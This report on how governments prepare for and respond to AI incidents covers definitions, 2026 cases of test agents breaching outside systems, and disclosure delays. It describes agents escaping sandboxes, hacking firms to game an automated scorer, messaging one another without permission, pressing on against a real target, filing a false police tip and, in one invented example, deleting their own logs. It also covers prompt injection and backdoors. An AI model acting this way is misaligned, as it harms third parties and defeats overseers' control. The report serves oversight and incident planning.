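# AI incident preparedness and response: what governments can do when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm

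## What counts as an AI incident and who responds to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) incident preparedness and response means preparing for, finding out about, stopping and learning from events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Much of this work falls to the companies that build and run the systems. Governments have a role because the harm often affects people who have no dealings with those companies, and because some steps that might stop it, such as ordering a cloud provider to switch off a customer's machines, need legal authority.

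The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue that opened in November 2020, held more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses by October 2025, including 279 added that year, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, both require companies to report certain events. In October 2026, after AI agents under test had entered outside companies' systems, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such incidents. These documents all use the word "incident" but mean different things by it.

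### Actual harm and possible harm

Most definitions start from harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before it proposed its own terms. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

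- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not.

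The wording is broader than it may seem. "Use" includes misuse, whether deliberate or not. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial loss counts as harm to property. An incident can also happen before the system's release, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training on proprietary material.

Two grades are more severe than a plain incident. A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or comparably grave damage to rights, property or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define "serious", and much of the disagreement starts with that definition.

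When 36 experts from governments, companies and civil society met in London in December 2025, they disagreed about what counts as an AI incident. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), an account of the meeting by the policy nonprofit The Future Society, records disputes over whether an incident requires proven harm, whether it includes deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, and whether it has to be a discrete event. Some participants wanted to count rapid job losses from automation, while others saw those as the technology working normally.

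The dispute over whether harm must be proven matters most in practice. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near-harm, but the statutes are much narrower. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria against ten documented events and found that most reporting duties under the AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only once harm has occurred. Only one trigger in SB 53, a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls, applies without confirmed harm. On the paper's reading, the escape or theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) counts under SB 53 only if death, bodily injury or property damage follows. This looks like a defect, because a developer would usually know that the weights had gone but have no way of knowing what somebody did with them afterwards.

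Slow, widespread harm also fits poorly into laws that assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the image generator Grok, whose users made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Any one image might rate as moderate harm, but the total rates as severe, and such laws have no way to add the images up.

### The AI system as target or as source

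*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) focuses first on control and second on harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this US guidance on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions in an environment toward a goal someone gave them. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US federal documents of late 2026 use for AI. The guidance defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or preserve human oversight. Such actions count whether or not they affect anyone outside.

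A footnote distinguishes a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines, roughly, as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, rather than by its target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another firm's server without being directed to. But a control incident need not involve a break-in. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation.

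The distinction matters to responders. Cyber responders normally look for an intruder and remove it. In a control incident, the source of the problem is the company's own agent, running on the company's hardware, perhaps with passwords the company gave it.

Differing definitions complicate comparisons between countries. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment, affects nothing outside it and stops when an engineer notices. Under the US guidance, this is a control incident. Under the OECD's definitions, it is a hazard because it caused no harm, and under the AI Act it is not a serious incident. Definitions of "near miss" also differ. The US agencies use the term for an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which is a step further from harm than the OECD's near miss.

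The guidance calls an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or email and the agent follows it as a command. It also excludes actions caused by an intentional backdoor, a concealed flaw that makes the model misbehave in response to a trigger. The agencies treat both kinds of action as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident.

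They give little reasoning for this, but an earlier NIST presentation suggests where it comes from. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divided incidents into those where AI is the object, under attack, and those where it is the subject, through misuse or malfunction. It put prompt injection in the first group, with model theft and data poisoning. When an agent acts on an injected command, there is an attacker to trace and a way in to close, and cyber responders have procedures for both. If an agent oversteps its limits without an attacker directing it, the fault probably lies in its training or in how the operator set up the task, and other copies of the same model may do the same thing.

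That works well for sorting events after the fact, but less well in the first hours. A company that sees its agent sending files to an unknown address cannot yet tell whether someone planted a command. Gomez and colleagues considered using intent as a criterion for escalating an incident to higher authorities, but dropped it because responders can rarely establish intent that early. They note that international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Requiring a known cause before accepting a report would delay an agency for little benefit, since the first steps (cutting the agent's access and keeping the logs) are much the same either way.

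### Misuse, malfunction and uninstructed action

In May, Raunak and Cihon put misuse and malfunction in a single category. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the same workshop, adds a third cause when it refers to harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". These causes call for different responses.

Misuse means that people use a system to cause harm, whether they have access to it or have hijacked it. The response has to deal with those people by closing their accounts, warning their likely targets and bringing in the police. In a malfunction, the system does its task badly, with wrong answers or biased rankings, and somebody has to withdraw or repair it and then review the decisions it has already made. In uninstructed action, an agent does something its operator had ruled out, and it may do so very competently. Responders have to stop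 the agent, cancel its credentials and look for copies or processes it left running before they work out why it acted as it did.

Malfunctions and uninstructed actions can overlap. Raunak and Cihon list reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose, as a malfunction. If an agent did this by bypassing a restriction, its action would now also meet the definition of a control incident.

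The evidence supports more causes than misuse, attacks and system failures. Hoffmann derived six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200. The other three are systems built to do harm, failures of the humans meant to supervise, and "integration harm", the unintended result of putting a system into a particular setting. Better security does not prevent integration harm. But none of the six quite describes an agent that skilfully breaks its limits, and Hoffmann warns that several mechanisms can operate at once.

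Four invented events show how the classes work.

| Invented event | Cause | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? | OECD class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extortion gang directs a commercial AI agent to break into a hospital's network. Operations stop for two days. | Misuse | Yes | No: people directed the agent | Incident; serious if a patient comes to grave harm |
| After an update, software that ranks emergency calls puts stroke cases too low. Two patients die. | Malfunction | No | No | Serious incident |
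| A purchasing agent with a €10,000 limit splits one large order into forty small ones to get round it. The bank blocks the payments. | Uninstructed action | Probably not | Yes | Hazard |
| Text planted on a web page makes an office agent email a customer list to a thief. The agent then deletes its own activity log, which nobody told it to do. | Misuse, then uninstructed action | Yes | Yes, for the deletion | Incident |

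The office agent incident fits two classes, and the company needs both responses. It has to warn its customers and help the police look for the thief. It also has to find out why the agent erased the log, which was the best evidence for telling the two parts of the event apart. The purchasing agent caused no loss, but every other firm that uses the same product would want to know what happened.

### When an incident becomes an emergency or a crisis

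Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) observed in *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* that some jurisdictions prefer "accident" to "serious incident", or "catastrophe" to "emergency". One workable way to distinguish incidents, emergencies and crises is by who has to act. The people who run a system can often deal with an incident by ordinary means. In an emergency, serious harm is under way or close, and somebody has to act at once, often with public resources. According to the trade journal article *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis* (DRJ), an incident becomes a crisis when its consequences need executive authority, outside accountability and coordination well beyond the people who handled the original failure.

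The hospital attack is an incident while the hospital's own staff can manage it, and an emergency once ambulances have to take patients elsewhere. It would be a crisis if the gang's agent struck forty hospitals in a night and ministers had to decide whether to order the AI provider to suspend its service. Scale is not the only factor. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues from case studies that framing determines whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a bigger threat that needs an exceptional response.

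Loss of control means that human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. A control incident can happen without loss of control, as when a developer stops its agent ten minutes after the agent oversteps its limits.

### What each actor can see and do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for governments in which an unreleased model copies itself today to rented cloud computers. Who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for responding, and what legal powers would that agency need? The answers are spread across several bodies, each of which sees only part of the event.

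The developer trains the model. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models. Developers see test results and early odd behaviour, and they can change a model they host, restrict accounts or turn the model off. They seldom see damage elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and add that developers see most of the hazards but have the least institutional incentive to report them. Developers cannot turn off copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

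The deployer puts the model into use. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, so OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. Deployers see how the system affects people, and they can usually suspend the service or remove an agent's access to tools. They know much less about why the model behaved as it did. The Future Society reports that confidentiality clauses typically prevent developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so neither can trace a fault to its origin.

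An affected third party may have no contract with anyone involved. If an AI agent enters a firm's server, the firm sees an intrusion and may well assume it is ordinary crime. The firm can block the traffic, save its own logs and complain. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October guidance leaves such victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does ask developers to open a channel for outside reports and to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on either.

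AI security institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the US CAISI within NIST, test advanced models and study their risks, so they have the technical knowledge to interpret a strange event. But they have little power over companies, which give them early access to models voluntarily, and the London participants thought that enforcement duties would damage that relationship. Sector regulators, such as those for health or finance, may be able to order a product out of use, and the emergency-call software would fall to one of them. However, The Future Society found that regulators lack the expertise to use their powers well and that few formal channels connect them to the institutes.

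Cyber agencies have the most practised response routines. CISA's draft update of the US cyber incident plan contains a severity scale and an annex on voluntary reporting (CISA, 2025). In December 2026, the agency called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026). Such an agency would respond to the hospital attack at once but might never hear of the purchasing agent.

Emergency managers deal with consequences, whatever the cause. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) lists their five missions in the US system as prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. They can move people and supplies without understanding the AI model, if someone alerts them. Countries differ on whether AI belongs in their emergency plans. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs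 an AI crisis plan*, which urges Australia to do the same. Mengesha and colleagues note that the UK's risk register treats AI as a chronic driver of other risks rather than an acute one.

A government's work on AI incidents has five stages: prepare, report, escalate, contain and investigate. Officials decide in advance who will do what. When they learn of an incident or a near miss, they pass it to someone with enough authority, make sure someone contains it, and find the cause so that they can correct the plans. The October guidance, written for companies, has a different order: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Reporting comes earlier for governments because an agency usually has to wait for someone to tell it about an incident, whereas a company can act on what it detects.

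In practice, the steps overlap. A developer may contain an agent before any official hears about the incident, and an investigation months later will depend on logs kept in the first hour. But one step can't replace another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes reporting as a one-way notice that gives authorities oversight, and response as the real-time work of containment and repair. One pitfall it lists is assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond.

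## The incidents of 2026 and how governments learned of them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Within three months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also acknowledged that their models had entered outside systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had also found their agents using US government websites in ways nobody intended. Officials rarely discovered these incidents themselves. Most seem to have learned of them from company announcements or the press coverage that followed, in some cases months after the event.

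### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it relied on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to keep the agents off the internet.

The sandboxes failed to contain the agents, which gained access to the public internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also got into a user's account at another company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model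 that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale in a more restricted form. The agents could also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that had been exchanging messages without permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the report with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing mark anyway. Early accounts, such as that of the programmer Willison (2026),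 had instead described an attempt to steal the test's answers.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the incident, and on July 16 it announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had also told local police about the attack before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The police may therefore have been the first public authority to hear of the incident, though they would have been told of an unknown intruder.

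OpenAI's staff saw the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Nobody connected this activity to the attack until July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

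In its account of those first days, OpenAI says it worked with outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the affected companies, among others. It names no government agency, though it may have told one. When the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company on August 4, they cited news stories for what had happened.

The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face's post-mortem described an agent that was mapping out what it could do, fairly cautiously. Adrien Carreira, one of the post-mortem's contributors, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Booth writes that observers nevertheless call the episode the first real loss-of-control scenario. It was plainly a control incident. The argument for calling it loss of control is that for nine days, from July 11 to July 20, nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents had got into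 another company's servers.

### The warnings OpenAI's staff had

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. On May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, reported the flaw to its maker and restarted the cyber tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

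Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count these as missed chances. Each time, somebody at OpenAI noticed something and the information went no further. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication after the July outage, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

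In the first days of its response, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut the research systems' outside connections. It reported that it had shut down all workloads on the research model's family by July 23, but then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. For the longer term, it promised stronger isolation, automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and tools for halting a whole class of tests at once. Staff who receive a severe alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In November the company said it monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

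OpenAI estimates, from its own reconstruction, that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert alone might not have been enough, given what happened to the June 27 alert. The 30-minute rule addresses the problem more directly. Staff had already traced the June activity to a test, so they could hardly have dismissed it as a false alarm.

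The independent investigation does little to help check the dates. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which ended six days before the alert that began OpenAI's response. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The public therefore relies largely on OpenAI's account of who at the company noticed what, and when. Hugging Face's July 16 announcement does provide one date that did not come from OpenAI.

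### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company checked more than 141,000 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026) dates the earliest case to April. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth breach.

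In one of the July cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched a fictional target's. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Over four runs it kept going after recognising that the target was probably real.

These breaches had a different cause from the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach an outside server without breaking out of anything. The misconfiguration doesn't excuse their carrying on once the evidence pointed to a real victim, and Anthropic treats the incidents as failures of alignment as well as of security.

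It is still in dispute when Anthropic's staff could first have known of the incidents. In a letter on August 10, members of Congress asked the company when each test began, when the model got into other companies' systems, and when Anthropic learned of it (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Anthropic's first reply did not say whether anyone at the company or Irregular, its testing partner, had seen unusual network traffic before July 23, and the Office of Representative Casar asked again in a follow-up. Anthropic went looking in a July review, but that does not rule out that someone had noticed something earlier.

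In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI said that the model had not escaped its sandbox and that it had found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Because AISI, a public body, ran the tests, it had the records itself and did not depend on a company to report the incident. Anthropic later paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models while it strengthened its defences.

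Much less is public about the other two developers. Meta said in August that one of its models had also hacked a real system during pre-release testing. Google confirmed a similar case in September, and The Indian Express reported that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

### Agents on public websites

The breaches in July and August involved companies' servers. News reports in September revealed that agents had also been active on ordinary websites. On September 7, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents had turned the wiki into a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, Nolan (2026) published a second story, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

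On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. It said the agents had seen only public information and that it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day the research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at sites in five states. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

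By then OpenAI had notified dozens of affected parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It was starting with cases where its agents might have bypassed security or disrupted a service. It used the term "agent spam" for unwanted posts that website owners might have to clean up. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first regarded the Hugging Face incident as mainly a security matter. A team looking only for security breaches could easily overlook a nuisance post on a wiki, even if the same tendency in the model caused both.

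On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round access restrictions or run commands on other people's servers. The company judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier breaches. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure.

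Two of the cases involved forms that officials might have acted on. Claude submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary visas through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of the applications when they came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The other was a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which an Anthropic model sent to the city's police on July 18, according to the police (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). A filter classed the message as spam, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic detected the submission in late September and told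 the police in early October, and police officials then met the company's representatives.

The harm in these two cases was slight, partly by luck. A spam filter can't be relied on to stop false evidence, and a better-written tip might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

### How long it took

The table gives the dates that are known, all in 2026. A dash marks a gap.

| Event | Occurred | Detected | Notice to those affected or to government | Published |
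|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16 (Hugging Face); July 19 (OpenAI) | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Claude models enter three organisations | Earliest in April | July 21–30, in Anthropic's review | – | July 30 |
| Fourth Claude breach | – | – | – | By September 9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | – | By August 4 | Government was the tester | August 4 |
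| Meta model enters an outside system | – | – | – | August |
| Gemini enters three companies | – | – | – | September |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | – | Weeks before publication | – | By September 7 |
| OpenAI agents reach at least 12 more websites | – | – | – | September 9 |
| OpenAI agents use SEC and Census sites | – | – | – | September 25 |
| Failed attempt on an Education Department site | – | By September 25 | By September 25 | September 25 |
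| 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | – | By October 9 | October 9 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | Early October | October 9 |

The break-in at Hugging Face began eight days before the alert at OpenAI. Hugging Face was notified one day after the alert, and the incident was made public a day later. The Philadelphia tip went undetected for about ten weeks. Anthropic then took perhaps a week or two to tell the police, and the public learned of the tip 83 days after the model sent it. The earliest Claude breach happened in April and was made public 91 to 120 days later, depending on the exact date. The first visa application did not become public for at least 131 days.

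Where the dates allow a comparison, most of the delay came before detection. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an event would have shortened the last few days of delay in the Philadelphia case, but not the ten weeks before them. The German wiki is the exception. OpenAI reportedly knew for weeks before it said anything, so a deadline would help there.

The visa applications also suggest that a company can search its records honestly and still miss incidents it didn't think to look for. Nineteen of the 20 applications came in August, after Anthropic had announced the results of its July review. That review looked for models that had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests, so it probably could not have caught a model that was allowed to browse but filled in a form it shouldn't have.

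### Who brought the events to light

With the three breaches that Anthropic announced in July counted separately, and each other row of the table counted once, there are 14 events. They came to light as follows:

- **Developer:** seven (the four Claude breaches, the visa applications, the police tip, and the use of SEC and Census sites)
- **Outside researchers:** two (the dozen further websites and the attempt on the Education Department)
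- **Victim:** one (Hugging Face)
- **Government tester:** one (the UK institute)
- **Unclear:** three (the German wiki and the cases at Meta and Google, which the companies confirmed but which somebody else may have noticed first)

The totals depend on what counts as one event. Outside researchers would be well ahead if each of the dozen websites were counted separately, and developers would be well ahead if each party that OpenAI notified were.

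Developers disclosed half of the events, but the timing makes this weaker evidence that voluntary disclosure works well. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, which came five days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI's responders might well have traced the stolen credentials to Hugging Face even if it had not gone public, since their own alert on July 19 was unrelated. But Hugging Face's records helped confirm the link within a day, and OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent once the attack was public. Transluce likewise found material on the open web about OpenAI's agents on government sites and took it to the company.

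No account suggests that any of the affected US agencies noticed first. The Education Department reviewed its systems and found no evidence of any impact, as one would expect after a failed attempt, so it had little reason to raise an alarm. The Philadelphia police had the tip in a spam folder for months. An agency that receives an odd form or a burst of web traffic cannot easily tell that an AI agent sent it, let alone whose agent it was.

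### What the incident databases miss

The AI Incident Database, one of two public catalogues that try to track AI incidents in general, relies on published reports. Its *Claude* page lists the attack by Claude Opus 4.7 as incident 1627. Identifiers are not an exact count, but comparing this one with the total for October 2025 suggests that the database added roughly 400 incidents in about a year. These cover every sort of harm, from deepfakes to faulty products, and control incidents at frontier developers make up a very small share.

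The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and uses AI to write its summaries. It has at least two overlapping entries for the events at OpenAI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated July 21, the day of OpenAI's announcement. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated ten days later, covers Hugging Face again and adds Modal. Its summary says that no agents left OpenAI's network. That may be true in that the models kept running on OpenAI's machines, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no outside systems were affected. The summary also lists Modal among the breached companies, whereas OpenAI says that its agents got into a customer's application there, and Modal says that its platform was not compromised. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official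 views.

The dates in these catalogues can mislead anyone studying disclosure delays. The AI Incident Database dates the Opus 4.7 case to July 30, the day Anthropic published it. An analyst who took that as the date of the attack would wrongly conclude that Anthropic disclosed it immediately.

The larger problem is that some incidents never reach the catalogues. A journalist can report an event only if someone outside the company knows about it or the company discloses it. When a model breaks a limit inside a laboratory and harms nobody, the only trace may be in logs that the company owns and may not have read. METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR could do this because it did not depend on news coverage to learn of them.

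Even an event that a company discloses may be hard to catalogue. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI published anonymised summaries for the dozens of parties it had notified. These precautions are sensible, but an editor working from such texts can't ask the victims for their accounts or tell whether two descriptions concern the same event. The editor may therefore record an announcement as a single entry even if it covers several incidents.

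The catalogues are still useful for harms that victims and reporters can see, but they are a poor guide to how often AI agents break their limits inside laboratories. Entries cluster from July 2026 onwards partly because companies searched old records, and at least one of the breaches they found had happened in April.

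## Plans and exercises before an incident

Officials heard about most of the 2026 incidents late and secondhand. Faster reporting would give them more time, but they would still need to know how to respond. In 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from its Fable model, and the company withdrew the model worldwide, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Concerns about the model's safeguards had been raised in informal talks, with no established process for weighing them. The department later lifted the restrictions. A preparedness plan settles as many of these decisions as possible before an incident.

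### What a plan contains

The table sketches a government's plan for one invented event, in which an AI agent of unknown origin is moving through hospital networks.

| Part of the plan | Entry for this event |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent is in three hospitals and still spreading. Nobody knows who runs it. |
| Decision-makers | A named health official decides whether to divert ambulances. A named cyber official decides whether to ask a developer to suspend a model. Each has a deputy. |
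| Contact list | Night-time numbers for hospitals, frontier developers and the large cloud providers |
| Threshold | The plan takes effect when a second hospital reports the agent, or when the first one turns patients away. |
| Rehearsed actions | Cut the affected networks off, save the logs, ask developers to compare the traffic with their own records |
| Spare capacity | An investigation team on call, paper forms, beds in neighbouring hospitals |

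Planners usually start with scenarios, since they can't name a decision-maker until they know roughly what the decision will be. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes three plausible scenarios: a model escapes its developer's control while automating AI research, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users bypass a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it examines how the US government would detect and respond to the threat, and notes the gaps. One gap in the escape scenario is that, before the emergency begins, some of the company's employees are worried about the new system but don't know whom in government to call.

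The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, along with regular government interviews of developers' employees. Officials also need to be able to reach the companies, which a contact list would allow at almost no cost. In July, Hugging Face told local police about an attack by an unknown intruder. An office with an up-to-date list of duty officers at frontier developers could have asked each of them whether its agents were running cyber tests that week. OpenAI's duty officer might not have known, but would have had a reason to check.

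*AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends a clearer division of responsibility among agencies, because harm from AI could spill across departments. It also recommends a standing unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, and "triggers" that put a plan into effect. Without triggers, someone has to argue for an emergency response while still unsure what is happening. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining in advance what counts as an incident, so that some of that argument happens earlier. It would also require AI providers to prepare a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier system.

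Developers need to rehearse their responses as much as governments do. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to write a control policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, and to have a way of stopping agents in place before they need it. The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, recovery and reporting. In July, OpenAI shut down the family of models behind most of the attack but missed a version that was still running. A drill beforehand might have shown that its inventory was incomplete.

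Spare capacity means people and equipment that are available in an emergency. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for incident response teams' "fly-away kits", the gear they carry to a site, to cover AI. Expertise is probably scarcer than gear. The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but they also test new models for the government, and a long incident would pull some of them away from that work.

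### A framework borrowed from biological security

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank concerned with extreme risks, published a preparedness framework for AI security incidents on 25 September 2025. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the framework's four objectives, which roughly divide the work between government and companies.

| Objective | Government | Companies |
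|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Secures access to information about threats from frontier AI, then uses it to assess risks and plan for scenarios | Supply the information |
| Prevention | Manages known threats in proportion to the risk | Do the same for their own systems |
| Preparation | Regularly tests and improves the readiness of the whole of society | Leading AI companies join the tests |
| Response | Directs fast action during an acute incident | Carry out the directions, and report serious incidents |

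The Centre considers the existing safeguards fragile because they depend heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. Governments would therefore need new emergency powers in law for the last row of the table.

It modelled the framework on the UK's approach to biological security and wants the government to publish an equivalent AI Security Strategy, so that one document covers the whole problem and ministers can be held accountable for it. It also draws on COVID-19 as a lesson in preparing for unlikely but very damaging events. The UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together because the early response to all of them has much in common. The model fits AI incidents well because their early response also has much in common, whatever the cause.

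The comparison with disease is weaker on information and control. Public health laboratories can find a new virus by testing patients, without anyone's permission, but a government can study an unreleased AI model only if the developer gives it access. Governments therefore depend on companies to anticipate AI incidents. A developer can also switch off a model that it hosts, which nobody can do with a virus. This is why so much of the Centre's response objective concerns directing companies.

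### The UK's plans for incidents involving AI agents

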